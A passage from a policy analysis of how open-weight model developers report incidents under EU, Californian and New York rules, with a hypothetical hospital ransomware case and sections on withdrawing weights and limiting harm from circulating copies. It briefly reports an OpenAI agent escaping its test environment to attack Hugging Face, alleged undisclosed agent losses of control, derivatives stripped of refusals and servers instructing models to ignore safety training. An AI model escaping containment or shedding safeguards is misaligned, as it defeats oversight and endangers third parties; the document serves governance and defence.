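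The initial report needs to cover only the first seven items. The root cause and the patterns can follow in an update, and the final report must cover all nine items. This order suits open-weight developers because the two-day and five-day deadlines don't apply to the item they are least able to complete. The final report is where they have difficulty, because they may still not have the conversation that led to the harm, which a host could quote.

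Item 7 deserves more attention than it is likely to get, because authorities may be able to compel a hospital to hand over a disk or a cloud company to preserve a customer's files, and a developer can't. A developer that recommends asking the police for a file's hash, and explains how to compare it with the published one, may get evidence it couldn't get alone. It can also suggest warning other organisations that use the same software.

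### What "to the best of their knowledge" allows

Signatories provide the nine items "to the best of their knowledge" and record what is missing. The amount of detail should match the severity of the incident. Signatories may redact information only as far as other EU law requires, for instance to protect a patient's identity, so embarrassment and commercial sensitivity are not sufficient grounds.

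The same measure commits signatories to investigate causes and effects. The phrase therefore excuses a developer for leaving information out only if it tried and failed to find it. Officials reading a report need to be able to tell whether the developer tried.

In the root cause entry, a developer could write that a third party modified the model, that it has no access to private copies and that the cause is therefore unknown. This may be true, but it would fit almost any incident with published weights and doesn't show that anyone investigated. In a better entry, the developer states that it has neither the prompts nor the outputs, that the police hold the attackers' server, that it asked for the logs on a given date and has had no reply, and that it is testing the derivative in the meantime. The cause is still unknown, but the AI Office can now ask the police for the logs.

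A good report separates gaps in the evidence that are permanent, because the user kept no logs, from those that can be filled once a victim or the police share what they have, and it gives a date for the next attempt to fill them. It also separates observation from inference. If a configuration file is the developer's only evidence, "a configuration file on the server names our model" is a better statement than "the attackers used our model."

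Reporting too much can also be evasive. A 200-page report on pre-release testing could hide the fact that the developer never investigated the incident.

A misleading report could be a separate breach in New York. The state's bill forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exception should cover an honest mistake about which derivative was involved, but it would not cover a claim that the model could not have helped the attackers if the developer's own tests had shown that it could.

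### The state forms

California and New York ask for only four things: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

An open-weight developer can usually complete three of these easily. The date may be approximate, the description can be as short as the facts allow, and a stranger's downloaded copy is not internal use. The reasons are harder to give, because the evidence that no human supervised a cyberattack is normally on the attacker's machine.

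Neither form has a separate field for the model's name, the root cause or the developer's response. A developer can put these in the description, and should at least name the model and say that someone else had altered it. Later corrections are voluntary, so a state office may receive one early account and never learn the cause, while the AI Office receives updates for months. New York's office could narrow this gap, because the bill lets it consider requiring more information after a critical safety incident.

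### Confidentiality, records and admissions

Confidentiality matters more for reports about published weights than for reports about hosted models, because a host can fix a flaw before the details leak. If a report explaining how someone removed a published model's safeguards leaks, the method will keep working on every copy of that version. Developers should put such details in a separate annex and send it through a secure channel.

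Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies the confidentiality rules of Article 78 to everything authorities obtain under Article 55, including trade secrets. California's officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security before passing a report to another government body. New York's office may consider these risks but doesn't have to. Both states exempt reports from public-records requests, but neither exemption expressly keeps a report out of a lawsuit.

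Signatories to the code must keep the information they gather about an incident for at least five years from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later. The incident clauses in California and New York set no retention period. For published weights, the evidence most likely to disappear is on other people's websites. An uploader can delete a derivative within minutes of a news report, so the developer should save the file, its hash and the page that described it as soon as it suspects an incident. The developer may have to delete evidence that contains patients' data sooner, because other EU law takes precedence over the code's retention rule.

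According to act legal, it is unclear whether the principle that a report admits no wrongdoing will hold in practice. The AI Office should give the principle some weight, but a court hearing an injured patient's claim is not bound by a recital in a voluntary code. The reporting clauses in California and New York contain no similar statement. In all three jurisdictions, a developer can reduce its legal exposure by reporting the facts and how strongly it suspects a link, without drawing conclusions about fault. Staying silent is riskier, because the facts may come out anyway, along with the date the developer learned them.

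### An attack on a hospital network in March 2027

In this hypothetical example, a company in Lyon has signed the code and published Alder, a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. Alder is too small to be covered by the Californian and New York laws. A stranger has uploaded Alder-Free, a fine-tuned version that no longer refuses requests.

On Monday 1 March, ransomware shuts down six hospitals in Belgium. The next day a newspaper reports that the attackers used "an uncensored AI model". An analyst at the company saves the article and writes to the security firm it mentions. Nothing yet connects the attack with Alder, so no deadline has begun. On Thursday 4 March, the hospitals announce that their backups are gone and that they have permanently lost the records of 30,000 patients.

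The security firm replies on Friday 5 March. It has found a configuration file with the name Alder-Free on the attackers' server, and a log of the model running on the night of the attack. Someone could have renamed another model, but the company now has a reasonable suspicion and counts its deadlines from this day. The loss of records may be a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, in which case the first report is due on Sunday 7 March. If the company treated the event only as a cybersecurity breach, it would have until Wednesday 10 March. The company is not sure how the AI Office would classify the hospitals, so it works to the earlier date.

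On Saturday the company saves the public copy of Alder-Free and compares its weights with Alder's. The close match confirms that Alder-Free comes from Alder, but not that the file on the server was Alder-Free, so the company asks the firm for the file's hash.

The company files the initial report on Sunday evening. It gives 1 March as the start date but notes that the attackers probably began earlier. It describes the loss of records and what the hospitals have made public about the attack, and identifies the model as Alder, probably the Alder-Free version. It cites the configuration file, the log and the weight comparison as evidence. It describes its response and recommends that the AI Office ask the Belgian police to preserve the prompts. It says it does not know how the attackers got into the network or what the model wrote for them.

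On 18 March, a patient whose treatment the attack had delayed dies. The code's ten-day deadline for reporting a death also runs from when the company became aware of the model's involvement. Read literally, the deadline expired on 15 March, which makes little sense for a death that happened three days later. The company sends an update on 19 March rather than waiting for the four-weekly report.

That report is due by Sunday 4 April. By then the firm has supplied the hash, which matches Alder-Free, and the police have shared 40 of the attackers' prompts. The company runs the prompts on both models. Alder-Free answers all 40, and the original Alder refuses 37. The company can report that removing the safeguards accounts for most of the help the attackers received. It must also report that the original Alder answers the other three prompts, which is a separate weakness.

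The company completes its corrective measures on 20 April, so the final report is due by 19 June. It files the report on 14 June 2027 and has to keep it until at least 14 June 2032.

In a variant of this case, Alder took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, people in New York can download it, and the attackers start an agent and leave it to pick its own targets. By the end of the first week, the agent has reached hospitals in Buffalo and Fresno. The European dates stay the same. The log that arrives on 5 March shows no human direction, but the known damage is only about $300 million, so the company does not yet have reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred.

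At 10:00 in New York on Tuesday 9 March, insurers estimate the destroyed equipment and data at $1.4 billion. The company now has facts that support a reasonable belief, so its report to New York is due by 10:00 on Friday 12 March. If 9 March is also the day of discovery in California, the report there is due by 24 March. The company has little reason to wait that long, since both reports have the same four parts.

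If the agent is still active on 9 March and threatens equipment that keeps patients alive, the company must also alert suitable authorities, such as the police in both states, by 10:00 on Wednesday 10 March. On a strict reading, it had no such duty on 8 March because the damage was still below $1 billion, but the patients were in the same danger, so a responsible company would have alerted the authorities then.

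### Reports and guidance so far

No report about a downloaded copy of a model appears to have become public. The known cases concern models that companies were running themselves, and even in those cases it has often been unclear whether a report was due. Hennis (2026) wrote in September, in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, that OpenAI had filed a report that the AI Act may not have required. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI had sent no formal report about a security incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company.

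In the best-known case, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that this incident was reportable in the EU but that future ones may not be. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California considered the incident below the threshold of its law. The two positions are compatible because the EU code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, while the Californian law generally requires death, injury or catastrophic damage.

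Publishing an account of an incident may not satisfy the AI Office. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office sent both companies requests for information in October after finding that the documents they had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. An open-weight developer would find the questions about monitoring the hardest to answer.

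California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' behaviour, under public nuisance and unfair competition law. According to Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, the suit alleges at least 80 undisclosed losses of control. Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) gives the alleged total as more than 80, of which OpenAI had disclosed 27. In both accounts, most of the alleged incidents were undisclosed.

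There is still little official guidance. The Commission's template is the main document for general-purpose models, since its draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover them. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations on 18 November that include wider incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's law, concludes that the state needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Neither document changes developers' current obligations.

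There are no public statistics yet, and the reporting page of Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* does not give the number of reports. Because the definition is narrow, the state's first annual summary, due from 1 January 2027, may list few incidents or none. The summary may also not help much in comparing open and hosted models, because the form covers whether an incident involved internal use but not whether it involved a downloaded copy.

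## Withdrawing or replacing the published weights

A developer that has traced an incident to its weights can withdraw them or publish a corrected version. How much either step helps depends mainly on whether the incident was an accident or deliberate misuse. A clinic whose chatbot has recommended a fatal dose will want a corrected model as soon as one exists, but a criminal who uses a model to write ransomware can keep using the old copy and has no reason to switch to a version that refuses.

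Many users fall between the two. A company that builds a product on the weights doesn't want to cause harm, but it may put off a change that costs money and requires testing. Some people would misuse a model if it were easy to download but wouldn't spend an evening looking for it.

| Measure | After an accident | After deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the official download | Stops new users from picking up the fault there | Delays people who don't know where else to look |
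| Asking sharing sites to remove copies | Removes faulty versions that honest users might choose | Makes copies harder to find, but leaves private ones |
| Checking the identity of later downloaders | Gives the developer a list of people to warn next time | Screens new downloads from the official page only |
| Changing or ending the licence | Little, since honest users have seldom broken it | Gives grounds to act against known companies |
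| Publishing a corrected version and a warning | Removes the fault for everyone who installs it | Almost nothing |

### Deleting the official download

A developer can delete its own download page without anyone's permission. An open licence lets people use the weights but doesn't oblige the developer to keep supplying them.

Deletion has to come very early to keep copies from surviving. If one downloader in 1,000 puts the file back online, the chance that at least one copy has reappeared is 63% after 1,000 downloads and above 99.99% after 10,000. The rate is hypothetical, but the outcomes of three real withdrawals were broadly consistent with it.

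In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required toxicity test. By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI had already put the largest version on its hosting service, and it left the model there and ran its own toxicity test, according to its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Novita AI, another host, was still selling access in October 2025, according to its *Microsoft WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

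The second case followed actual misuse. Microsoft (2025) released VibeVoice, which generates long recordings of speech, on 25 August 2025. On 5 September it announced that it had removed the code after finding people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". The weights of the largest model also disappeared from Microsoft's page. *vibevoice-models*, a page that collects copies, dates the first surviving upload to 4 September, the day before the announcement. The uploader, aoi-ot, had about 18,200 downloads roughly a week later, though this figure is from an unofficial copy of the uploader's page. A converted copy, *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, was still available in August 2026.

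Microsoft's withdrawal was also only partial. The company's own collection, Microsoft's *VibeVoice*, still offered a smaller model from the same family in July 2026.

The third case provides the best figures on how long an old model stays in use. RunwayML, a company that makes image and video tools, published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022 and removed it from Hugging Face in 2024. An article reproduced by the AI Incident Database tentatively links the removal to questions its writers had asked about child sexual abuse material. A community account had put the model back by 7 September 2024. That account's page, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, showed 3.77 million downloads in April 2025 and 2.36 million in November 2025.

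These figures are probably monthly, because Hugging Face normally counts downloads over the past month. They include repeated automatic downloads by software, so they are a poor measure of how many people use the model. Downloads fell by only 37% in seven months, even though ZXC172, in *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, describes the model as several major generations out of date. The model's age could explain the fall as easily as its withdrawal could.

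Download counts include only people who found a copy, so the number who gave up when the official page disappeared is unknown in all three cases. Deletion may therefore deter more casual misusers than it appears to from these counts.

### Asking sharing sites to remove copies

A developer can't delete a copy from someone else's page, so it has to persuade the site to remove it. The developer can cite copyright, a law that makes the content illegal, or the site's own rules.

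Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a rights holder can send a notice asking a site to remove a copy, and a site that does so promptly avoids liability for hosting it. The sender must state a good-faith belief that the copy is unauthorised. But a permissive licence authorises such copying, and a developer that knowingly claimed otherwise could be liable for the false notice. The uploader of *VibeVoice 7B* relies on the model's licence and invites any rights holder who reads it differently to send a complaint under the Act. Copyright also may not protect weights at all, since an automatic process sets their values.

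In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to accept notices about illegal content. A model isn't illegal merely because it is dangerous, but some derivatives may be illegal, such as image models trained to produce child sexual abuse material.

A site's own rules can cover more than either law. Bengio and colleagues point out that Hugging Face and GitHub can adopt terms for removing models modified for harmful purposes. Such terms cover a harmful derivative even if its maker complied with the licence, but they may not cover an unaltered copy of the original. The site decides each case.

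When RunwayML published Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stability AI, the company most closely associated with Stable Diffusion, asked Hugging Face to remove the model, calling it a leak of Stability AI's intellectual property. In the public thread *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face flagged the page as disputed, asked both companies to comment openly and kept the option of disabling the page. Stability AI then withdrew the request, and the page stayed up. A developer should be ready to answer similar questions about its rights before it asks a host to remove weights.

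It also has to find the copies, using the same hashes and weight comparisons that identify a seized model. Searching by name isn't enough. For example, amazingvince's *Not-WizardLM-2-7B* is a copy of the smallest WizardLM-2 model, despite its name. It makes sense to start with the most downloaded copies, because one community page can account for millions of downloads.

After an accident, the developer can often ask uploaders to add a warning or swap in the corrected file instead of removing their copies. The uploader of a popular mirror has no reason to want patients to receive wrong doses and may agree, and users will then find the change on the page they already visit. After misuse, the uploader may have made the derivative because it has no safeguards, in which case the developer has to turn to the hosting site.

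### Checking who downloads the weights

Developers can also keep the official page but restrict later downloads. On Hugging Face, users of a gated model have to log in, share their contact details and accept the terms. The developer can approve all requests automatically or review each one by hand. A stricter version would require proof of identity or of a position at an institution.

The legal basis for requiring approval before download is simple, since nobody has a right to receive the weights from the developer. EU data-protection law limits what the developer may collect about applicants and how long it may keep the information. The licence also needs to forbid passing the weights on, because under a permissive licence the first person approved can lawfully publish them for everyone else.

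Access terms alone don't prevent leaks. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models only to approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly about a week later. Meta sent takedown requests, but the files continued to circulate.

Restricting downloads to approved users after an incident is even less effective, because many people already have the weights and anyone the developer turns away can get them from a mirror. The restriction inconveniences honest users most, since their software may stop working until they obtain an access key. Controlled downloads do the most good when used instead of full release, and Tse and colleagues list them among the alternatives to it.

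Gating still has one advantage after an accident, because it gives the developer a list of recipients, which published weights otherwise lack. The developer can then write to them directly if the corrected model also turns out to have a fault. Collecting email addresses is enough for this purpose, though it is of little use against criminals, who can give false ones.

### Changing or ending the licence

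The licence determines what a developer can prohibit once people have the weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined 500 leading open-weight models. Of these, 61.4% had permissive licences, most commonly Apache 2.0 (223 models). Another 17.8% had custom licences with rules on acceptable use, as Meta's Llama models do, and 3.4% were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate use policy.

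The Apache 2.0 copyright licence is expressly perpetual and irrevocable. The developer can publish its next version under stricter terms, but it can't withdraw permission for the old one. It also grants the licence directly to anyone who follows the conditions, so someone who downloads an old copy from a mirror next year will have the same rights. A licensee who sues over patents in the work loses the patent licence, but that exception has nothing to do with safety.

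The MIT licence, which Microsoft used for VibeVoice, is less explicit. It grants permission to anyone who obtains a copy and contains neither the word "irrevocable" nor a termination clause. A developer could argue that it may revoke a permission it gave for free. People who have built products in reliance on that permission would have a strong counterargument, and most lawyers and developers treat the licence as lasting. Consistent with that view, the *vibevoice-models* page lists the withdrawn model as still under MIT.

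Custom licences can give the developer more power. Meta's Llama licences allow Meta to end the agreement if a user breaches it, after which the user must stop using the model and delete it. If a company in Ohio sold a fraud tool built on Llama, Meta could terminate its licence, demand deletion and sue if the company refused. Meta might have no way to contact an anonymous fraudster, who would ignore the demand anyway.

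Terminating a licence for breach is least useful after an accident. A hospital that ran a faulty model exactly as documented has not breached its licence, so the developer has no ground to terminate it. The hospital is also the user most likely to stop using the model when asked. The threat of termination is probably most useful against companies that host or resell a derivative and have a business to lose, and as support for a takedown request.

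Licence terms can also get lost when people publish derivatives of a model. *Don't Trust the Label* (Hassan, 2026) cites a finding that 65% of the models on Hugging Face carry no recognisable licence tag. Someone who downloads an untagged derivative may never have seen or accepted the original restrictions. The developer would then have to rely on copyright, which may not protect model weights.

### Publishing a corrected version

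Casper and colleagues describe how OpenAI restored the previous version of its hosted model GPT-4o after outsiders found in 2025 that an update had made the model excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. When a model's weights are public, each user has to install the replacement.

A developer needs no special permission to publish replacement weights, but only a few licences encourage users to switch to them. Under the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, which applies to Stable Diffusion 1.5, users must make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. A developer could enforce that term against a company it knows is using the model, though a company that delays switching to test the new version might still be making reasonable efforts.

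The developer must also decide whether to replace the file under its existing name or publish the new version under a new one. Software that loads a model by name from Hugging Face normally fetches the newest files when it is online, unless its programmer has specified a particular version. Replacing the file therefore reaches some users who never read a warning. But it also changes a product's behaviour without its maker noticing, which is hazardous in medicine, where the maker may have tested and certified one exact version. Careful companies specify the version for that reason, so a silent replacement tends not to reach them.

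A new name makes the difference visible, but people still have to act on it. Developers often provide neither a new name nor another clear sign. *Exploring the Lifecycle and Maintenance Practices of Pre-Trained Models* (Koohjani and Costa, 2025) cites an analysis of more than 52,000 models in which 40.87% of updates to weight files weren't reflected in the model's name. A hospital technician who finds two files with the same name can't tell which one gives the wrong doses.

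A reasonable compromise is to put the corrected weights where software looks by default, give them a new version number, and publish the hashes of both files. The warning should describe the harm, list the affected versions, and recommend what to do in the meantime, but it doesn't have to explain how to trigger the fault. Someone intent on misuse can still learn something by comparing the two versions, but only about a weakness the old file already had.

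Derivatives take more work to update because their makers have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected weights. If they trained only a small add-on file, it may work with the new version without retraining, but they still need to test the combination. Makers who have lost interest in their models will not do this work.

### How many users a corrected version reaches

No study has measured how quickly users replace a model after a safety warning. The closest evidence concerns ordinary maintenance. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, followed 451 series of releases from 310 open-source projects that use pre-trained models. Programmers removed a model at least once in 37 of these series and replaced one with another in 23. They therefore removed or replaced a model in at most 60 of the 451 series (13%).

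The same data give a rough rate. Among 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases, 47 included a removal and 25 a replacement. At most 72 pairs, or about 2.6%, therefore involved dropping or replacing a model. If p is that share and a project issues n releases after the warning, the chance that it has made such a change by then is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Releases per year | Dropped or replaced a model after one year | After two years |
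|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 19% |
| 12 | 27% | 46% |

The formula assumes that every release is equally likely to bring a change. It fits the data fairly well. For 6.2 pairs, the average number per series, it predicts 15%, and the observed maximum was 13%.

For a corrected version, these percentages are too high in that they count the removal of any model, while the developer needs users to replace one particular model with its successor. They may be too low in other respects, because programmers have more reason to act on a warning about deaths than on routine news, and because the study didn't count files that a developer replaced under the same name.

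Programmers' stated reasons suggest that news from the model's developer seldom prompts a change. Of the 328 changes for which Banyongrakkul and colleagues found an explicit reason, 12 followed the retirement of a model or function and 11 followed an update to a model or related software. Projects also tend to add models and keep the old ones (additions made up 89% of all changes), so a program may end up containing both the corrected version and the faulty one.

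Public warnings about unsafe files have had a limited effect as well. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged, mostly for files that can run hostile code or contain hidden backdoors. They found 3,757 of these models (22%) in public code on GitHub, across 5,040 projects. The study was a snapshot, so it doesn't show how many projects had dropped a flagged model, and some may have adopted one before the warning. Others used a flagged model only for testing.

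A fault can persist in a model's derivatives after the model has been flagged. One flagged model in this study had 24 derivatives, and only four of them (17%) had moved to a safer file format, even though this fix takes far less effort than retraining. The faults in the study were in the files rather than the models' behaviour, but a warning about wrong doses would have to go through the same channels.

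It would also have to reach people who don't know that they depend on the model. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 95 programmers who use models from Hugging Face and found that only 31.4% traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. If a clinic's supplier uses a compressed copy of a fine-tuned version of the original, roughly two in three such programmers would never look at the original's page. The true share who trace further back may be lower than 31.4%, because only about 5% of those invited responded, and people who care about documentation were probably more likely to answer.

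On this evidence, a developer that only posts a new file and a warning should expect most products built on the old weights to still be running them a year later. It can do better by writing to the companies it knows are using the old weights, starting with those that serve many patients or customers, and by asking hosts to switch their customers to the new file. It can measure part of its progress by searching public code for the old name every month, much as Nguyen and colleagues did. The results would also be more informative to the AI Office than the date the corrected file went online.

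### What a withdrawal costs

When a developer withdraws or replaces published weights, researchers lose the exact version they need to reproduce earlier work, and outside investigators may lose the version that caused the incident. The developer should keep a copy and offer it to both groups. Honest users' software may also suddenly stop working before they have tested a replacement.

Some users will turn to a mirror when the original weights are withdrawn. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, aki0327 reported that they couldn't download Stable Diffusion 1.5 to train it further because the page showed only an error message. A reply recommended a community copy with the same content. Anyone who uses that copy has to trust a stranger, though the copy may be sound. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on hostile pages that imitate popular models. Such a page is more convincing when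 the real one is gone.

Withdrawing a model can also draw attention to old copies. WizardLM-2 might have remained one release among many, but its deletion made the news, and readers learned that the model was still available. Mirrors of VibeVoice also became more attractive because they had something Microsoft no longer offered. Nobody has measured how many downloads this kind of publicity adds. Publicity is mostly welcome after an accident because it helps the warning reach people who need it, but after misuse, people who had never heard of the model learn that it can do something serious enough to justify withdrawal.

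The case for deleting the published weights is strongest when a corrected version is ready, because honest users can switch to it. It is also strong in the first hours after a release, when few people have a copy. Deletion achieves less when millions of people have already downloaded the model and someone has just misused it, but it still makes the weights a little harder to find and stops the developer from supplying them.

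Whether it withdraws or replaces the weights, the developer should remove the old files but keep the page. Microsoft left a dated explanation where the VibeVoice code had been, while visitors to RunwayML's page found an error message. A page that lists the hashes of the withdrawn files, gives the reason for their removal and links to any corrected version can still warn someone who follows a link from an old tutorial two years later.

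## Limiting harm from copies already in circulation

A developer can't remove the copies of a model that people already hold, so any further protection depends on others. Hosts can block misuse on their own servers, companies that build on the model can install filters, cloud and security firms can look for signs of an attack, and likely victims can prepare for one. None of them has to do what the developer asks. According to Tse and colleagues, the main ways left to limit harm after release are through distribution platforms and the companies that deploy the model.

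The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists "offering tools for other actors to use" as an example of a safety measure for reducing a model's systemic risks, and signatories' incident reports cover any action they recommend to the authorities. A signatory could therefore present a filter written for hospitals, or a request that a national agency warn hospitals, as part of its response to an incident.

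### How much use runs through hosts

A hosting service can protect all its customers in an afternoon, but a private copy changes only when its owner acts. The effect of these measures therefore depends on how much use is hosted and how much is on private copies, and nobody has a reliable count of either.

Hosted use is large. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) gives figures from two companies that run open models for others. Together AI says it handles more than 400 trillion tokens a month, and Fireworks says it handles more than 40 trillion a day, or about 1,200 trillion a month. On Vercel's gateway, which passes customers' requests on to many hosted models, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 28% in late June 2026 to 62% two months later. Those shares cover only Vercel's traffic and exclude models run on private machines.

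The best evidence on private machines comes from those left open to the internet. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a year of daily internet scans for servers running Ollama, a popular program for running open models on one's own hardware. The last scan, in February 2026, found 16,059 servers. On the generous assumption that each read and wrote 500 tokens a second continuously, together they would have handled about 21 trillion tokens a month, roughly 1% of the total for Together AI and Fireworks. But the scans couldn't detect machines behind a firewall, where careful owners keep them, so private use as a whole must be larger by an unknown factor.

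The split between hosted and local use probably depends on model size. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that those with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about 75% of downloads. Many of these models run on an ordinary computer. Alibaba's Qwen family leads in downloads, largely because of its small models, while DeepSeek, known for very large ones, leads on the hosting gateway OpenRouter. Systemic-risk models tend to be large, so hosts probably handle a larger share of their use than they do for open models in general.

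Download counts are a poor measure of use, as Lambert and Brand acknowledge, because a company may download a model once and serve thousands of people with it. A host's share of ordinary use is also weak evidence of its share of deliberate misuse.

### Companies that host the model

After an incident, a host can close the accounts involved, put a filter in front of the model or stop offering the affected version. The developer can make this easier by sending hosts the prompts that trigger the fault, the hashes of the affected files and a ready-to-install filter. Hosts that have no contract with the developer may still cooperate, because their customers don't want a faulty model. A developer could also give cooperative hosts early access to its next release.

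Hosts' customers can switch models quickly. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), GLM 5.2 only reached the gateway on 16 June but handled 76% of its model family's tokens that month. Those customers wanted the new release. They would have less reason to hurry for a version that only corrected a rare fault, but the host can set a date for shutting off the old one. It makes sense for the host to install a filter at once and give customers a few weeks to test the replacement, unless the fault is dangerous enough to justify breaking their products.

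Replacing the original weights on a host's servers won't correct the models derived from them, which may have inherited the fault. The hosting company Fireworks says that more than 95% of its traffic goes to models specialised on customers' own data, according to Constellation Research. A filter placed in front of such models works sooner than correcting each one, though the host has to check that it suits each product.

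Blocking an account has a less lasting effect than blocking a kind of request, because a customer expelled by one host can open an account with another the same day. The developer should therefore write to every host it can find, including small ones. Some expelled customers will download the weights instead, though the cost of running the largest models will delay or discourage others.

### Companies that build on the model

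A safety advisory is a public notice of what is wrong with a product and what people who depend on it should do. An advisory about a model should cover known derivatives as well as the official versions. Any precaution it recommends should be specific, such as "switch off dosage answers for children," which a builder can do the same day, rather than "use the model with care."

The developer can publish a set of test questions with the advisory so that builders can check whether their altered copies have the fault. The set has to be large enough to reveal a fault that appears only occasionally. If the fault appears in one answer in 100, 100 independent questions have a 63% chance of revealing it and 300 have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Ten questions have only about a 10% chance, so ten good answers are little evidence that a copy is free of the fault.

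The developer can also supply a guard model, usually a smaller model that screens requests and checks answers before the user sees them. Anyone who runs the weights can turn it off, so it offers little protection against people who want the harmful answer, but it is a good measure after an accident. Tse and colleagues find such filters useful for preventing accidental misuse, deterring unsophisticated users and giving builders a starting point for their own protections. A guard model also keeps working after a builder's fine-tuning has weakened the main model's refusals.

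People also access open models through programs such as Ollama, which could display the advisory when someone loads an affected file, provided the program recognises the file's hash. Xu and colleagues similarly recommend that developers of such software make it more obvious when the program itself is out of date.

### Cloud and security firms

Some people run a downloaded model on a machine they rent from a cloud company. Even without seeing the model's output, the company can tell when the machine accepts requests from the whole internet, and it can warn the customer or shut the machine down.

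Strangers can use an open server at its owner's expense. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security research team SentinelLABS, found 175,108 Ollama servers open to the internet over 293 days of scanning. Almost half offered models that could use tools, for example to run code. At least 201 had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training. A criminal could generate phishing messages on an open server without paying for computing power or leaving records with a commercial host. The owner may be careless but is also a victim, and would probably welcome a warning.

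Cloud companies can reach many of these owners. In the scans by Xu and colleagues, ten providers accounted for 46.69% of observations, with each server counted once for every day it appeared. Alibaba Cloud alone had almost 10%. Half the internet addresses appeared on five days or fewer, so a single round of warnings would soon be out of date. Xu and colleagues therefore favour automatic notices from the providers. Home machines are harder to reach. SentinelLABS placed about a third of the servers on large clouds and another third on telecom and home networks, and could not classify the networks behind nearly a fifth.

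The developer can help security firms recognise misuse by giving them the hashes of harmful derivatives, the instructions that usually come with those files, and recurring patterns in the code the model writes. These signs have to be specific, because a rule that flags every server running a Qwen model would mostly catch honest users. A match with the hash of a derivative made for writing malware is a good reason to look more closely. Criminals can change a hash by altering the file slightly, so the developer has to keep the list up to date.

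### Possible victims and public authorities

After misuse, the people most willing to act are those the next attack could hurt. Although they can't change the model, they can often fix the weakness the attackers exploited. If a model has helped someone break into a hospital through an old remote-access program, other hospitals can update that program without knowing anything about AI. The same approach can work outside computing. Tse and colleagues mention mandatory checks by companies that make DNA to order, which could stop a dangerous sequence whichever model helped design it.

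A developer can't easily warn thousands of hospitals or water companies itself, because it doesn't have their contact details and they may not trust a message from a company they don't know. National cyber agencies and health regulators have the contacts and the credibility. The developer can use the recommendations in its incident report to propose a warning, draft the text and name the organisations most at risk. If the danger is immediate, it should also call the relevant agency directly, because the AI Office may need time to pass on a recommendation.

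Early warning helps defenders most when they receive it before attackers learn the same facts. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before publishing the weights. After an incident, a developer can do something similar by giving its findings to affected software makers a few days before the public advisory.

Such a head start can be short. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises a report of 29 October 2026 in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. Once a fix appears in public code, defenders may have only the time a capable model needs to work out what it repairs.

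### How open-source software handles faults

For decades, makers of open-source software have dealt with copies they can't recall. Under a practice called coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw normally tells the maintainers in private, and both sides agree on a date to publish it together with a fix. The flaw also gets a number in a public catalogue, usually called a CVE number, which suppliers, hospitals and scanning programs can all use to identify it. Users learn of the flaw from an advisory and install the fix themselves.

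Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to keep records of events, shows how well this can work and how long it takes. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately told Log4j's maintainers that attackers could take over a machine by getting Log4j to record a certain line of text. The flaw became public on 9 December, and a fix followed within about a day. Google's engineers counted more than 35,000 affected Java packages. Most contained Log4j only because another package did, so many companies didn't know they had it.

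The security firm Tenable found the flaw in 10% of the machines and programs it examined that December, and in 2.5% the following October. By then, 72% of organisations still had at least one vulnerable machine or program. Of the machines and programs that were still vulnerable, 29% had been fully repaired and then become vulnerable again. A US government review board concluded in July 2022 that vulnerable copies would stay in use for years, perhaps a decade or longer. Vulnerable copies remained in use even though the fix was free, the publicity was worldwide and users badly wanted to be safe.

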